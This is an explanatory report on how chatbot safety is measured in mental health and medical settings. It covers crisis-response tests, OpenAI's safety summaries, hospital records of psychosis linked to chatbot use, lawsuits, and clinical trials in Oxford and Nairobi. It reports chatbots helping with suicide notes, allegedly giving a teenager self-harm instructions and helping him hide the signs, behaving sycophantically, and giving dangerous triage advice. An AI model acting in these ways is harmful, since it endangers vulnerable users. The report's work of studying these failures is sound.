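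Transluce could test the older models only through the API, because their makers had removed them from the consumer apps. GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in ChatGPT in the Princeton tests by Kirgis and colleagues, so ChatGPT's users probably saw a smaller improvement than these figures suggest. For newer models, Transluce found the apps were not generally safer than the API, apart from banners that direct people to crisis services.

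A study of much longer conversations, reported by 404 Media, had similar results. Over 116 turns, a simulated user came to believe that the world was a computer simulation. GPT-4o was among the riskiest models and GPT-5.2 was among the safer ones.

The remaining failures resemble those the CCDH found. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes how models in the Transluce tests urged a user to seek support and, in the same reply, helped with a farewell note or a story about suicide. A grader that only checked for a hotline number would pass such a reply, while one that failed any reply with harmful content would not distinguish it from the replies older models often gave, which had harmful content and no advice to seek support.

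Progress between releases was uneven too. *Beyond Simulations*, apparently by the maker of a rival chatbot called Ash, tested three versions of GPT-5 on 30 questions related to suicide. The original gave a direct answer 54% of the time, GPT-5.1 68% and GPT-5.2 60%. Some of the questions carry little risk, so a direct answer isn't necessarily harmful. On the questions clinicians had rated most dangerous, the original and GPT-5.2 almost never answered directly, while GPT-5.1 did 14% of the time, mostly because of a single question.

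In October, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that Common Sense Media had found failures in five key areas. Such a finding can identify what needs fixing, but it can't show how often teenagers encounter the failures.

### Risk that becomes clear over time

Many of these tests grade one reply at a time, but a harmless request can become dangerous because of what the user said earlier. A question about the maximum dose of a medicine means something different when the person asking it mentioned an hour earlier that they wanted to die. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a May 2026 update that addresses this problem within a conversation and across separate ones.

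A specially trained model connects separate conversations by writing short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs. ChatGPT receives them only when they are relevant to a serious risk, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. The company tested the update on artificial high-risk conversations.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% better | 16% better |
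| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% better | 52% better |

OpenAI says that "safe-response performance" improved by these amounts but doesn't give the underlying rates. If 50% better means 50% more safe responses, the safe share could have risen from 40% to 60%, which would cut failures by a third, or from 60% to 90%, which would cut them by three quarters. These figures therefore aren't comparable with the 65% fall in failures that OpenAI reported in October.

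On that reading, the rate of safe responses before the update can't have been higher than 67%, since a 50% increase from anything higher would exceed 100%. At least a third of the responses in the long suicide and self-harm conversations would therefore have been unsafe. Yet in October OpenAI had reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations. Both figures could be correct, because the conversations in the newer test were designed to reveal the danger gradually. A developer who had relied on the 95% figure would have had no reason to look for this weakness.

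The summaries could also introduce errors. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A false note about an earlier conversation might make ChatGPT cautious with someone who was never at risk. OpenAI found that in ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. That is some reassurance about everyday quality, but measuring user preference had failed to reveal sycophancy a year earlier.

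In September 2026, OpenAI released a broader test. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) notes that most earlier evaluations focused on emergencies. People also ask ChatGPT about everyday stress or a difficult relationship, and bad advice there may do damage that no crisis test would detect.

### Patients, lawsuits and missing rates

No published study appears to have compared users' outcomes before and after either update. The closest evidence comes from hospital records. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received behavioural health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients whose chatbot use had, according to the notes, worsened psychotic symptoms. Seventeen of them were having their first psychotic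 episode.

Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. If the cases had been spread evenly over the period, only about 16 would have come after that date. But chatbot use was growing, and clinicians were probably more likely to ask about it once "AI psychosis" had become familiar. ChatGPT was the documented product in only 15 cases. Bergson and colleagues say their study can't establish causation.

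They also suggest that their prevalence estimate of 0.013% agrees with OpenAI's finding that 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But their estimate is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's figures are shares of messages or of all users in a single week. OpenAI also counts people whose symptoms have nothing to do with the chatbot. The similarity is therefore not evidence that either estimate is right.

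Records from one hospital system would be unlikely to reveal a benefit from the October update. After GPT-4o's release, Vanderbilt's clinicians documented about one case a month. At that rate, six or seven cases would have appeared between the update and the end of the records. If the update had halved the rate, about three would have appeared, but a count of three or fewer would occur about 10% of the time even if the rate hadn't changed. A convincing study would need many hospitals, and ideally chat logs showing which version the patients had used.

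Axios reports that OpenAI, Google and others face multiple lawsuits over people who killed themselves after discussing suicide with a chatbot, and that Florida has also sued OpenAI. In one case from the summer of 2025, the parents of a teenage boy in California allege that ChatGPT gave him instructions and helped him hide signs of self-harm. Courts may or may not accept these allegations about particular people, but if they are true, very serious failures happened.

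We can't tell from the lawsuits how common such failures are or whether they have become rarer. The number of suits depends on publicity, lawyers and whether families find the chat logs. Families may also sue long after a death, so a suit filed in 2026 may concern a version that OpenAI has since replaced. A rise or fall in lawsuits after October 2025 therefore would not show whether the update had worked.

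The 65% fall in undesired replies in real traffic doesn't show how much harm fell either, partly because it counts mild and severe failures together. Suppose 95 of every 100 undesired replies were clumsy and five encouraged someone to act on a delusion. The 35 left after a 65% fall could still include all five dangerous ones, or none of them, in which case harm would have fallen by much more than 65%.

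ChatGPT's user base also grew, from about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published the October results to more than a billion by September 2026. If the lower failure rate had lasted and users had raised these subjects as often as before, the total number of undesired replies would have fallen by about 56%, not 65%.

Some users may also have avoided the safer model. When GPT-5 first replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, people who had become attached to the old model complained, and OpenAI quickly restored it for paying customers. OpenAI can reduce this risk inside ChatGPT by sending sensitive conversations to safer models, but it can't do that for people who switch to another company's chatbot. Those people would no longer count in OpenAI's failure rate, whether they got better or worse.

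## Medical advice tested on members of the public and in clinics

Medicine is the best place to test how a model's behaviour affects people, because clinicians already count wrong diagnoses, wrong prescriptions and hospital visits. Much of the medical research that uses LLM judges stops before measuring these effects. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 such studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* and asked how well the judges' verdicts matched those of experts.

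Two studies of people using GPT-4o seem to contradict each other. Members of the public who used it in an Oxford experiment did no better than people who mostly searched the web, while clinicians who used it in Nairobi made fewer errors.

### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues reported the Oxford experiment in a February 2026 journal article, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. A first version came out in April 2025 as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*.

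Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves as the patient, and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was usually a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 responses, with at most two from any person.

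When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, respectively. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies that just under half of its answers included one. None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in choosing the right course of action, which matters more for safety. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

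The GPT-4o users were still more likely than the control group to say they would recommend LLMs to friends or family for medical purposes. A developer who relied on this feedback would have thought the chatbot was helping, much as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update.

The participants weren't ill and earned £2.25 each, so they may have tried less hard than a worried patient would. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may hold better conversations.

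### Where the right answer got lost

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant includes one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the figures fell by about 26 percentage points from the first row to the second, and by at least 34 more from the second to the third.

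Part of the first loss came from users leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only some of the important information. In nine of those, the user never added more symptoms. One person given the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Doctors deal with this by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an older outpatient study in which doctors made a diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history. That diagnosis matched the final one for 66 of 80 new patients.

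The models also made mistakes. Some focused on one minor detail in a message or added wrong suggestions to correct ones. GPT-4o told one user with symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to lie down in a dark room and told another to seek emergency care. The researchers describe the two users' messages as very similar, but only one user mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which a doctor would have asked about.

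The second loss happened when users chose among the suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly better than random picks from the models' suggestions. But the scoring made this loss look worse, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, with no penalty for wrong ones. A participant who copied down everything the model suggested would have scored about 69%.

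### Exam questions and simulated patients

To see whether a standard benchmark would have predicted these results, the researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. In 56 of 60 comparisons, the models scored higher on the exam questions than people using them did in the study. In several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. The exam scores for each scenario were also largely uncorrelated with the users' results.

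This lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because some scenarios had very few matching questions (only six for tinnitus), and noisy scores can hide a real relationship. On their own, GPT-4o chose the right course of action 64.7% of the time and Llama 3 only 48.8%, yet neither model's users did significantly better than the control group. Three models are too few to show whether this holds generally.

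Simulated patients were little better at predicting how people would do. When GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, well above the human results. Scenarios in which simulated patients did worse at choosing an action were only slightly harder for people, and the two groups' success at naming conditions was unrelated. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. These results are a reason for caution about the mental health tests in which a language model played the user, although those tests measured the chatbot's replies, not the user's decisions.

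Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a newer consumer product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, but without any users. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, they gave it 60 written cases in 16 variants each. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of responses to emergencies. That figure is the average of 88% for a severe asthma attack and 16% for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. On four textbook emergencies, including stroke, the chatbot made no such errors in 128 responses. The 52% figure therefore depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

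The test also made the chatbot pick one of four letters and didn't let it ask clarifying questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) criticises this format. Advisory Board (2026) reports a similar objection from OpenAI, which says people are supposed to give the chatbot more context through follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect real users to fare worse than their written cases, because people leave out symptoms. The chatbot could learn of some of these symptoms by asking questions, but only a test with real users can show how many.

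### A second reader in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, sends an officer's notes to GPT-4o at set points in a visit, such as after the officer enters a diagnosis. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell means a moderate concern that the officer can choose to read. A red pop-up means a serious concern that the officer must acknowledge, but the officer still makes every decision.

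Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the tool's introduction in 15 clinics between January and April 2025. They report 39,849 visits, though the visits in their two groups add up to 39,579. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians in each clinic to have the tool. The study included 57 clinicians with it and 49 without it.

A panel of 108 physicians graded the written records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. On their five-point scale, a 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. GPT-4.1 also graded the visits. Errors were less common in the group with AI Consult, by the amounts shown in the table.

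| Type of error | First month, physicians | Main period, physicians | Main period, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% | 47% |
| Investigations | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% | 19% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% | 22% |

In the main period, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that, by the physicians' standard, diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it.

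The physicians saw only the records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end. Some of the improvement could therefore reflect better documentation of the same care. The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained a treatment error, with a kappa of 0.22.

The last column shows why it matters who does the grading. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians more than they agreed with each other, but it found a much larger reduction in treatment errors than they did. Clinicians had spent weeks revising their notes in response to GPT-4o's alerts, so another OpenAI model could easily have overrated the results. Korom and colleagues raise this possibility. The problem resembles training a chatbot with one judge model and testing it with a related one, except that here clinicians learned from the first model.

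Active rollout seems to have mattered a great deal. In the first month, clinicians often ignored the alerts, and 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and showed them how their rates compared with their peers'. That share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors became statistically significant only in this second period. Penda had also adjusted the alerts and fixed slow software during the first month, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement. But the tool used GPT-4o throughout, so a higher benchmark score can't explain it.

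None of this produced a clear benefit for patients. In calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group (p = 0.23). Only about 39% of patients answered, and the study was too small to detect a difference of that size. Patients' behaviour may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

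OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### The same tool in a trial of patient outcomes

A more rigorous test of outcomes followed almost immediately. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis.

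The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians who didn't know the patient's group decided which cases counted as failures.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
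| Deaths or hospital stays | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore doesn't show a benefit, though a modest one is still possible. The raw result pointed in the opposite direction, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other.

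The experts again preferred the records of clinicians who had the tool. In a sample of 2,000 visits, these clinicians had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds for the treatment plan. Yet the tool didn't detectably improve antibiotic prescribing for fever or the treatment of high blood pressure. In both Penda studies, graded quality rose but patients' health didn't measurably improve.

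This result doesn't prove that the better grades were worthless. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, which is a large effect to expect when most patients recover anyway. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of the 1,000 red alerts that experts reviewed, and the trial added no incentives to use the tool. It began four days after the earlier study ended, in mostly the same clinics, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from AI Consult.

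An average can also hide a rare but important success, because one case would hardly change a count of treatment failures. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinician who credits the tool with helping to catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed.

### Why the clinicians did better

| | Oxford | Penda, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| User | Member of the public playing a patient | Trained clinician |
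| Task | Work out what is wrong and where to go | Check notes and decisions |
| Workflow | User decides what to type and which suggestion to believe | Software sends the notes, and serious concerns interrupt the visit |
| Comparison group | People free to use other sources, mostly web search | Clinicians without the tool |
| Measure | Match with doctors' answers | Errors in written records |

Penda's set-up reduced both of the losses in the Oxford experiment. GPT-4o had better information because the clinician had already examined the patient and written down the findings. The clinician could also recognise much of the bad advice, and the model only had to point out a problem in an existing plan. Improving on the control group was also easier at Penda, because its clinicians used the tool on top of everything they normally did, while Oxford's chatbot users relied on web search much less than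 their control group did.

The last row may also explain part of the contrast. Fewer recorded errors doesn't necessarily mean less harm, and neither study showed that anyone's health improved. Because the studies differ in all five rows, they can't show which difference mattered most.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the workflow. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash to help people in the Google Health app prepare for a doctor's appointment. The control group's chatbot had a minimal prompt, while the other participants' chatbot had a prompt telling it to gather background, explain what to expect and build a list of questions for the doctor. The analysis covers 802 US adults.

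| Share of positive ratings | Minimal prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: preparation was comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Clinicians: content fitted the patient's situation | 90.4% | 98.9% |
| Participants: felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Participants: knew what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |

Both groups used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a benchmark score for it could not have predicted the difference between them. This supports the view that much of the Oxford loss was avoidable, although participants only reported how they felt. Google's researchers ran the trial and randomised 5,960 people, most of whom never had a conversation that qualified for the analysis. Every group had a chatbot.

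The clinicians' and participants' ratings were not significantly correlated. Tan and colleagues tested whether any correlation exceeded 0.30, so a weaker one could exist. Even so, developers shouldn't substitute one kind of rating for the other.

In another 2026 study, 98 patients at a Boston clinic talked to a Google chatbot up to five days before their appointments, while doctors monitored the conversations. The chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that no conversation broke the safety rules under which the doctors would have ended it, although in up to six they stepped in to correct the chatbot or add something. Without a comparison group, the study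 can't show whether the patients were better off.

### A trial that could put a value on a benchmark point

The 2025 Penda study used a single model, and the Oxford experiment's three models differed in maker, training and use of web search as well as in benchmark score. Neither study randomised models by score, so neither measures how much a one-point increase in score reduces harm.

A trial could answer the question for the medicine chatbot as follows:

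1. The developer picks eight versions with widely spaced scores on a fixed benchmark such as HealthBench, and has physicians check the grades. All eight use the same interface and instructions, and none is less safe than chatbots people can already use.
2. Researchers randomly assign people who take warfarin or another risky medicine to one of the versions or to their usual sources of advice. Participants don't know which version they have, and the developer doesn't update any of them during the trial.
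3. Pharmacists label a random sample of the real conversations from each version.
4. Assessors who don't know the assignments count wrong doses, bleeds and hospital visits over six months, using health records and interviews.

The main analysis would relate harm to the score of the version each person used:

log-odds of harm = a + b × benchmark score + u

Here, a sets the overall level of harm, b is the change for each benchmark point, and u allows versions to differ for reasons other than their scores. Suppose four of the versions scored 40, 50, 60 and 70, and that 20, 19, 17 and 16 of every 1,000 users, respectively, came to harm. A straight line fitted to those numbers falls by 1.4 cases per 1,000 users for every ten points. The estimate would apply only to that benchmark, that range of scores and similar patients.

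A trial needs enough versions as well as enough patients. If it compares only two versions, any difference in harm could come from their tone or the length of their replies, however many patients take part. Having too few patients would make a real effect hard to distinguish from chance. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, detecting a fall in harm from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 people in each of two groups, and detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.8% takes about 73,000 in each. Agweyu and colleagues similarly report that detecting modest changes in rare events could take more than 100,000 patients.

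Researchers could recruit fewer people by counting a more common outcome. If 20% of people took a wrong dose during the trial, about 6,000 in each group would be enough to detect a fall to 18%. But many wrong doses do no harm, so researchers would still need to track injuries, even if they could estimate the injury rate only roughly.

The trial could also give half the users of each version a structured prompt like the one Tan and colleagues tested. That would show whether a developer prevents more harm by raising the benchmark score or by getting the chatbot to ask better questions. The pharmacists' labels would help show where any failure occurred. If higher-scoring versions gave no safer advice in real conversations, the benchmark would be a poor guide to the chatbot's behaviour. If they gave safer advice but users took just as many wrong doses, the problem would lie in what people told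 the chatbot or did with its answers.
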